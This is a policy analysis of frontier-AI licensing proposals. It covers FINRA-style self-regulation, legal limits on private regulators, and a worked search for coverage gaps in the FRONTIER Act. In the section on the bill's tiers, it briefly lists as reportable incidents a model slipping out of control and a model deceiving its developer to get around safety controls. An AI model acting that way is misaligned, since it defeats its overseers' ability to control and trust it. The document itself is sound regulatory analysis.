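> (1) The authority may exempt a class of developers or models only by a rule, after publishing a draft and allowing 45 days for comments. (2) It may exempt a single developer only by a written order that gives reasons, sets conditions and expires within 180 days. It must publish the order within seven days, but may leave out technical details that would help someone cause serious harm. (3) It may stop a release immediately if it has evidence of serious and imminent danger. The stop ends after 21 days unless a court extends it. (4) Nobody may rely on a letter or other informal assurance from staff as an exemption.

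Subsection (3) would have given the government enough time in June, since Anthropic's models were offline for 19 days. Under subsection (4), a start-up with an unusual product would lose a cheap way to get an answer, but the authority could partly make up for this by deciding simple applications quickly.

The law should also let competitors challenge an exemption in court, even though they may sue only to protect their business. Easterbrook observed that the futures exchanges would sue only if a new system was good enough to take business from them, which probably meant it was good for investors. But their lawsuit forced the SEC to answer a question it had avoided for years.

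### A FINRA for AI

Several proposals would give much of the authority's work to a self-regulatory organisation modelled on FINRA. Thomas (2026) argued for this in April in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. Google adopted the structure in June, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a similar plan in July. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop another.

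An industry body could pay for expertise that the government struggles to hire. Thomas suggests about $1 million a year for a good AI engineer. It could also move faster than a government agency. For example, minor changes to FINRA's rules take effect as soon as it publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Every frontier developer would have to follow the same rules, so one that tested its models carefully wouldn't lose customers to a domestic rival that skipped the tests.

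| Proposal | Who takes part | Who runs it | Who supervises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Hassabis | Frontier developers, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of US release | A board of independent technical experts, in Hassabis's version | The federal government |
| Treasury plan | AI developers to be vetted, with a role for them and Wall Street in setting standards | Not public | The SEC |
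| Thomas | Any organisation with a model trained on at least 10^26 operations; foreign developers follow the rules without a vote | Independent members, who outnumber the industry's by two or three | A new agency built from the Commerce Department's AI testing centre |
| Cato Institute | Depends on the risk, such as cyber or biological | Several specialised private bodies | The federal agency that already covers each risk |

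Google's proposal would have developers submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Thomas would also require testing of models that developers use only in-house.

The Treasury plan was the least settled. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which carried the Bloomberg report, said that the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan but the president had not reviewed it. It was unclear how the body would raise money or what it would test. In September the administration was reportedly still considering the plan. A mandatory body would need an act of Congress, which has not passed.

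The obvious worry is capture, in which an industry gains control of its own regulator. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, but an AI body might have a dozen, each with a lot of political influence. The Council on Foreign Relations compares industry-funded testing to the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and lost the public's trust in 2008. It wants the writing of safety standards to be funded only by neutral, non-industry money.

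Thomas's changes to the design between April and July should help. The April version gave every member a board seat and relied on fees from developers. In the July version, developers elect a smaller group of industry members, and the money comes from a charge on companies that supply computing power, so no single developer could threaten to withhold a large part of the budget.

### Who sets the threshold

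Whoever sets the membership threshold decides who has to pay for compliance and who gets to vote on the rules. Compliance costs burden small developers most, so a large developer could gain from a threshold low enough to include a challenger with, say, $200 million in revenue.

But if hospitals and banks bought only from members, the large developers might instead want a high threshold, to keep the challenger out. They would also want to protect their votes. Five large developers control every industry seat if they are the only members, but not if a lower threshold admits twenty small ones. It is hard to predict which incentive would be stronger, so it isn't enough to watch for incumbents pushing the threshold in one direction.

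Incumbents fought over a similar boundary in securities regulation. In 1994 the SEC adopted a record-keeping rule that treated electronic trading systems as broker-dealers. The New York Stock Exchange and the dealers' association strongly opposed it, according to WatersTechnology's *To The Dismay of NYSE Et Al., SEC Deems Instinet Et Al*. The exchanges had an obvious interest in burdening their competitors, but four years later the SEC agreed that many of these systems were functionally equivalent to exchanges. An authority should therefore hear incumbents' arguments about the threshold but not let them decide it.

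Proposals that disagree about much else agree that members should not set the threshold. Thomas would have the government supervisor set it, replace it with a capability test when one is ready, and designate individual developers that had structured themselves to avoid it. The Cato Institute would leave this decision to the federal testing centre and split the rest of the work among several bodies. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), an opinion article by an executive at an advocacy firm, also opposes letting members set the threshold, and proposes ending any mandatory scheme after five years unless Congress renews it.

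The same reasoning applies to exemptions. If the members voted on whether to exempt a start-up, they would be deciding how much it cost a competitor to operate. They could give technical advice, but the government supervisor should make the decision.

### Legal limits on private regulators

The Constitution limits how much power Congress can give a private body. Courts have allowed private organisations to help regulate an industry if public officials keep the final say. The SEC, for example, has authority over all of FINRA's rules. Thomas notes that some courts have suggested a supervisor must also be able to rewrite a private body's rules.

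The most relevant recent case involved Alpine Securities, a broker that FINRA tried to expel through a fast-track procedure. In 2024 a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably couldn't expel Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the merits, because expulsion would effectively put it out of the securities business. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge. Similar lawsuits have challenged the private body that regulates horse racing.

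An AI body could therefore test models and recommend that the government block one, but a block that took effect before government review would be legally risky. In an emergency, the supervisor would need to issue the order itself.

The Cato Institute warns that this supervision could remove the speed that made self-regulation attractive. In the 1930s an SEC chairman said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hope never to use it. By 1975 Congress had given the SEC much more control over the exchanges' rules and disciplinary decisions. An AI body might similarly end up working like a slow federal agency.

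A private body might still offer some independence from the president. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, presidents can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so Thomas relies on a nonprofit board that only its own members can remove. This protection is incomplete because the president could still appoint a supervisor who vetoes the board's rules or budget.

### The case against any licence

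One reason to oppose licensing, even with all of these safeguards, is that it could entrench large developers. A licence makes official permission valuable, and large developers have the lawyers, staff and political contacts to get it. Just Security argues that the leading companies may prefer a discretionary system if they trust their own influence, and that making the 2026 process mandatory would lock in their advantage.

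Thomas replied in April that frontier models already cost billions of dollars, so compliance costs would hardly keep anyone out. That answer works for companies at the frontier but is weak for a challenger with $200 million in revenue. Newcomers such as BATS and IEX did become securities exchanges, but they started under the exemption, so they are evidence only that licensing allows competition when small firms have a lighter route. A law that closed every exemption to prevent migration would greatly strengthen the objection that licensing entrenches incumbents.

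A more serious objection is that approval could be politicised. A president who controls the licensing authority could delay a critic's model and approve a friend's. The Center for American Progress imagines officials naming one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election, but not the other's. The risk is greater because AI testing is too unsettled for anyone to say precisely what a safe model is, so an official can find a technical reason for almost any decision.

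The events of 2026 show that favouritism is possible, but two cases are too few to tell whether the government acted out of favouritism or caution. Anthropic had been in a legal fight with the Defense Department since February, so the June export controls looked to some like retaliation. However, the government restricted OpenAI's release two weeks later, and it lifted Anthropic's controls once the company had added safeguards.

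Supporters of a statute can reply that the government already exercises this power, and that written criteria, deadlines and appeals would restrain it. The opponents' best answer is that a licensing law would give a hostile president a power that companies can now resist, since courts would probably strike down a mandatory permit system that had no basis in statute, as Just Security expects. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI complied with the government's moves, though both called them excessive. A statute would probably be an improvement, but only if it also stopped officials from using export controls or private requests to get around its procedures.

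The last objection is that licensing would slow progress. Willison (2026) quotes Ball's argument that developers recover much of a model's cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up. Suppose a new model would earn $400 million a month for six months. If competitors catch up on a fixed date, a 30-day review costs its developer $400 million, or a sixth of that income. Customers also lose a month of any benefits from the model. If the tests can't reliably find dangers, the delay benefits nobody.

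A developer loses much less from a delay if its competitors have to wait too, but foreign competitors might not have to. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled more expensive American models. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly over government approval of models. The dates don't fit that explanation well, because the American delays had lasted 12 and 19 days and had only just ended, while a model like Kimi K3 takes months to build. Sacks's point would be stronger if reviews routinely took 90 days.

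The delay from a review also depends on whether developers can plan for it. A developer that knows it faces a 30-day review can submit its model while it finishes its own tests, and might lose only a few days. OpenAI had less chance to do that with GPT-5.6, because the government asked for a limited release when the company was already planning an open one.

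## Worked example: testing the FRONTIER Act for gaps

A government review can delay only the developers that the law covers, so it makes sense to test a bill's coverage rules before debating the length of reviews. On July 23, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with two more Republicans and two more Democrats (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

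The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would license only "independent verification organizations", private bodies that would assess the largest developers' safety measures, and not the developers themselves. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these verifiers, and would have to revoke a licence if, for example, a verifier lost its independence from the AI industry. Developers would not need approval to train or release a model. Larger developers could not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee, but the bill gives the Under Secretary no power to reject a truthful statement.

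The coverage rules still suit the test because a licensing law would also have to define a frontier model, set thresholds, count affiliated companies together, deal with in-house use and provide for updates. If Congress later required a licence from every "large frontier developer" and borrowed this bill's definition, any developer outside that definition would be exempt from the licence too.

### Three tiers and an emergency power

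| Tier | Who is in it | Duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the time of its release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; file the disclosure statement; send a summary of the risks from in-house use, normally every three months |
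| Very large frontier developer | The same, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Retain a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it. Critical safety incidents include theft of a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls.

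The auditor checks whether a developer follows its own framework, while the verifier judges whether the framework and the developer's other safety measures are good enough. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from certain kinds of incident.

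The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer in any tier to suspend or restrict the development, release or in-house use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would require only a preliminary determination and last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful disobedience could mean ten years in prison.

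The developer could demand a hearing within the department, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. But no court could review a provisional order until a final order followed, except on constitutional claims. A provisional order could have covered the whole 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's models in June. The Secretary would have to send Congress a copy of the order within three days, but would not have to publish it.

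The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This would limit the informal control that the government exercised in 2026. But an official who cited a different reason, such as keeping hacking tools away from foreign nationals, could argue that export controls were still available.

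### A lab with no revenue

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 discussion draft in the U.S. House of Representatives, had no spending test. Its $50 million revenue test, based on the previous calendar year, would have left out a lab funded by investors rather than revenue. It counted a developer as large only if its revenue was above $500 million.

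Suppose a lab has spent $3 billion over the past three years, trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and sold nothing. Under the July bill it is a frontier developer, because the lowest tier no longer has a revenue test. It must report incidents, publish a report if it releases the model, and obey emergency orders.

But the lab isn't a large frontier developer. The definition requires a developer to pass "both" tests, and the lab fails the revenue test despite spending three times the required amount. It needs no safety framework, audit or disclosure statement. If it has released nothing and had no incidents, the Under Secretary may not know that it exists.

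The July bill therefore only partly fixes the problem with the June draft, though it does much better with labs that have a little revenue. A lab that earns $20 million a year and spends $1 billion would have had no obligations under the June draft. Under the July bill, it counts as large because its revenue over 36 months comes to $60 million. The bill also repeats the test on the first day of every month, so a fast-growing developer would move up without waiting for a new calendar year.

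The bill doesn't define "gross revenues", so it is unclear whether interest counts. If the lab kept an average of $1.5 billion in the bank at 4 per cent, it would earn $60 million a year in interest, or $180 million over the period. If that interest counted as revenue, the lab would be a large developer after all. It could probably avoid this by having its investors pay in instalments.

An organisation that spends $1 billion on AI can afford an audit, so the simplest repair is to drop the revenue test:

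> A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, incurred at least $1,000,000,000 in AI-related development expenditures during the preceding 36 months, counting at market value any computing it received free or at a discount.

The last part is needed because the bill counts only amounts "paid or incurred", which seems to leave out donated computing. The top tier needs the same change, because a lab with $30 billion in spending and $4 billion in revenue would not currently need a verifier.

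### A capable model just below the line

Suppose a developer's only large model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train. If training efficiency triples each year, as in the earlier example, the model is about as capable as one that took 2.7 × 10^26 operations a year before. It still falls below the bill's threshold, so its developer has no obligations under the bill. The emergency power doesn't cover the model either, because it applies only to frontier models.

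The developer could cross the threshold later, because the bill counts computing used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run. Another 1.1 × 10^25 operations would bring the total to 1.01 × 10^26. The bill doesn't specify whether to count failed runs or computing used to generate training data. It also doesn't combine the computing used for separate models.

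A developer outside the bill also lacks some of its protections. The clause that makes emergency orders the government's exclusive tool covers only frontier developers, so officials could still use other powers against the smaller model, without the bill's deadlines and hearings.

A drafting error complicates this test. The July text prints the threshold as "10✖26", which literally means 260 operations, so almost any general-purpose model would qualify. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives the correct figure, 10^26, and a court would almost certainly treat the other version as a misprint. The bill's cross-references should also be corrected, since it carries fines of $1 million a day. They cite the definitions by letter, but the definitions are numbered. The letters do match the numbers in alphabetical order, so subsection (l) is definition 12.

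Lowering the threshold would catch this model but miss the next one. The bill could instead let the Under Secretary add individual models:

> "Frontier model" also includes a foundation model trained using more than 10^25 operations that the Under Secretary designates by written order, after finding that it performs about as well as a frontier model on published tests for dangerous capabilities.

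This would work only if developers notified the Under Secretary of models above 10^25 operations and the department ran the tests. Publishing the tests in advance and letting developers challenge a designation in court would reduce the risk of favouritism.

### Somebody else's open weights

Suppose a foreign developer publishes a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and an American company with 12 employees fine-tunes it using 10^20. How the bill applies depends on which part of it a court emphasises.

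A model's computing total includes "the original training run" and later fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model therefore seems to be a frontier model, because the definition doesn't require the same company to have done both. But the company that fine-tuned it is a frontier developer only if it "has trained" such a model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the threshold, and it used a millionth of that amount.

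On the broad reading, thousands of small businesses that adapt large open models could count as frontier developers and have to publish a report with every new version they release. On the narrow reading, a company that deliberately removes a model's safeguards would have no obligations under the bill. The narrow reading seems more likely to prevail. Obernolte said the bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), and a 12-person company is not one of the largest developers and did not do most of the training.

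The emergency power goes further here than the rest of the bill. An order against a model also applies to modified versions of it and to later models trained largely on its outputs. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who know about the order and act in concert with them. Someone with no ties to the developer who downloaded the weights before the order probably isn't bound.

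A separate rule for modifiers would remove the ambiguity:

> A person that modifies a frontier model trained by somebody else is a frontier developer of the modified model only if it makes that model available to others and either (A) used more than 10^25 operations to modify it, or (B) knowingly weakened its safeguards or trained it to assist with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons.

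A business that adapts the model to answer customers' emails would have no duties under this wording. The word "knowingly" protects a company that fine-tunes for a harmless purpose and accidentally weakens a safeguard, but it also gives a careless company an excuse not to check.

### A model that stays in-house

Suppose a lab sells customers a weaker model and keeps its best one for its own staff, who use it to write software and design experiments. The bill handles this case better than the enacted state laws do. A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether to use a model internally at all. The California and New York rules are weaker because they include the word "extensively" without defining it. A very large developer's verifier must also assess internal use, and the Secretary can suspend that use.

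The lowest tier has much less protection. The public report is due only when a developer "deploys" a model, meaning it gives a third party access. A lab in the lowest tier that never releases its best model would have to file only incident reports, unless the Secretary issued an order. The two gaps combine for the lab with no revenue.

The definition of "deploy" also excludes third-party access for "the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. This exclusion is reasonable for outside testers, but a developer could give 50 paying customers a six-month preview, ask them for comments and call it an evaluation.

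A lab might argue that its in-house model isn't a foundation model, because the bill covers only models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". The argument would probably fail for a model that writes commercial software. It is stronger for one used purely in research, since US courts have sometimes read "in commerce" more narrowly than "affecting commerce". Changing "in" to "in or affecting" would resolve the question.

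The bill already lets a developer delay publication when it releases a model confidentially for security reasons, provided that the Under Secretary gets the report on time. The same channel could cover in-house models:

> Before first using a frontier model internally for any purpose except training or testing that model, a frontier developer must send the Under Secretary the report it would owe on deployment.

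The bill gives the Under Secretary no general power to inspect developers or demand their records, so a lab's failure to file might come to light only if an employee reported it. The June draft protected AI whistleblowers from retaliation, but the July bill dropped that section. The bill's confidential channel for reporting incidents is open to the public, so an employee could still use it, but the bill wouldn't stop the lab from firing that employee afterwards. Restoring the June section would be an easy improvement.

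### A group split among affiliates

The bill combines the revenue and spending of affiliates, which should stop a group from splitting itself up to stay small. But it defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", or is controlled by or under common control with it "through such intermediary". Securities rules usually cover control exercised "directly, or indirectly through one or more intermediaries", but the bill omits "directly".

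Suppose a technology company with $100 billion in revenue owns all the shares of a lab that has no revenue and has spent $12 billion in 36 months. Together they pass both tests for the top tier. Read literally, though, the definition of an affiliate requires an intermediary, and the parent controls the lab directly. The parent's revenue therefore doesn't count, and the lab stays in the lowest tier. If the parent put an empty holding company between itself and the lab, the two would be affiliates and the lab would need a verifier.

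It is hard to believe that the sponsors meant this, and a court might refuse to read the definition so literally. The June draft had the same wording, though, so nobody corrected it in the seven weeks between the two texts. A developer facing years of audits would have good reason to try the argument. The bill also doesn't define "control". A repair could borrow the 25 per cent test that the SEC proposed for dark pools:

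> An affiliate is an entity that controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another entity, whether directly or through one or more intermediaries. The Under Secretary shall presume that anyone able to vote 25 per cent of an entity's shares controls it.

A corporate group could also have one company train the model and a sister company sell access to it. The sister company has trained nothing, so it isn't a frontier developer and doesn't have to report. The first company might have to report when it hands the model to its sister, but only if a sister company counts as a "third party", which the bill leaves unclear. The law should treat a release by an affiliate as a release by the developer.

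### Thresholds that can only rise

The bill lets the Under Secretary "increase" the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending by regulation after public comment, but not lower them. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must review the thresholds and publish a decision on whether an increase is warranted.

The instructions for setting thresholds conflict with the limit. The Under Secretary is supposed to choose thresholds that cover the models and developers presenting catastrophic risk and no others. The Under Secretary is also supposed to account for gains in efficiency, which are a reason to lower the computing threshold. But if the Under Secretary found that models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could help people build biological weapons, he or she would have to ask Congress for a new law to cover those models.

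The bill doesn't explain the limit, but two reasons seem likely. First, inflation and cheaper computing would bring more and more ordinary companies under the law if the thresholds couldn't rise, and Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, said the bill focuses on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance. Second, raising a threshold only removes duties, while lowering one would let an appointed official impose duties, and potentially large fines, on companies that Congress never meant to cover.

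These are good reasons for letting the dollar thresholds rise, but they are weaker for the computing threshold. Suppose that in two years the Under Secretary raises it to 3 × 10^26 operations to keep the number of developers steady. If efficiency triples each year, the largest exempt model would be as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10^27 operations today, or 27 times the original threshold. It isn't clear that the Under Secretary could reverse the increase. An agency can normally repeal its own regulations, but a developer could argue that this repeal would lower a threshold.

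The Canary Institute, which is preparing comments on the bill for its sponsors, wants to reverse the clause for computing, so that the Under Secretary could lower that threshold instead of raising it. The cost of lowering it would be modest, because the expensive duties depend on revenue and spending. A small developer newly above the line would owe only reports on its models and incidents, and would come within reach of emergency orders. But a threshold that can only fall has the opposite defect. If 10^26 operations became routine for harmless models, the Under Secretary could do nothing to reduce the paperwork. A power to move the threshold both ways seems better:

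> The Under Secretary may by regulation increase or decrease any threshold, but may not set the computing threshold below 10^25 operations. The Under Secretary shall review the computing threshold every year and publish reasons for changing it or leaving it alone.

The minimum of 10^25 partly addresses the worry about giving an official too much power, since Congress would have set in advance how far the law could extend.

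State laws might normally fill the gaps, but the July bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. This bar would protect anyone who builds an AI model, including developers too small for the federal tiers. New York could not, for example, require incident reports for models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations.

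The bar could even remove duties that already exist. Suppose a frontier developer earns $600 million a year and has spent $800 million on AI over 36 months. California counts it as large and requires a safety framework. The federal bill requires none, because a developer that has spent less than $1 billion falls in the lowest tier. The word "new" might mean that older state laws survive, but Rep. Lori Trahan's office listed the California, New York and Illinois laws among the clause's targets.

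### Where the bill stands

The House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of early September. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic cosponsor, had hoped for a September markup, the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that he also wanted new language on containing models, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

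Two competing House plans appeared on November 19. Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published their own outline, announced in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). By early December, that outline had become a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act.

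*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the two with the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill from Adam Schiff. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so the updated FRONTIER Act has apparently dropped the July bill's bar on such laws, which made that bill's gaps harder to fill. Hashim and colleagues called the updated FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three.

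None of the three bills is law. Only the MONITOR Act would create a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Because the licence requirement applies at release, it would not cover a model that stays in-house unless another part of the bill addresses internal use.
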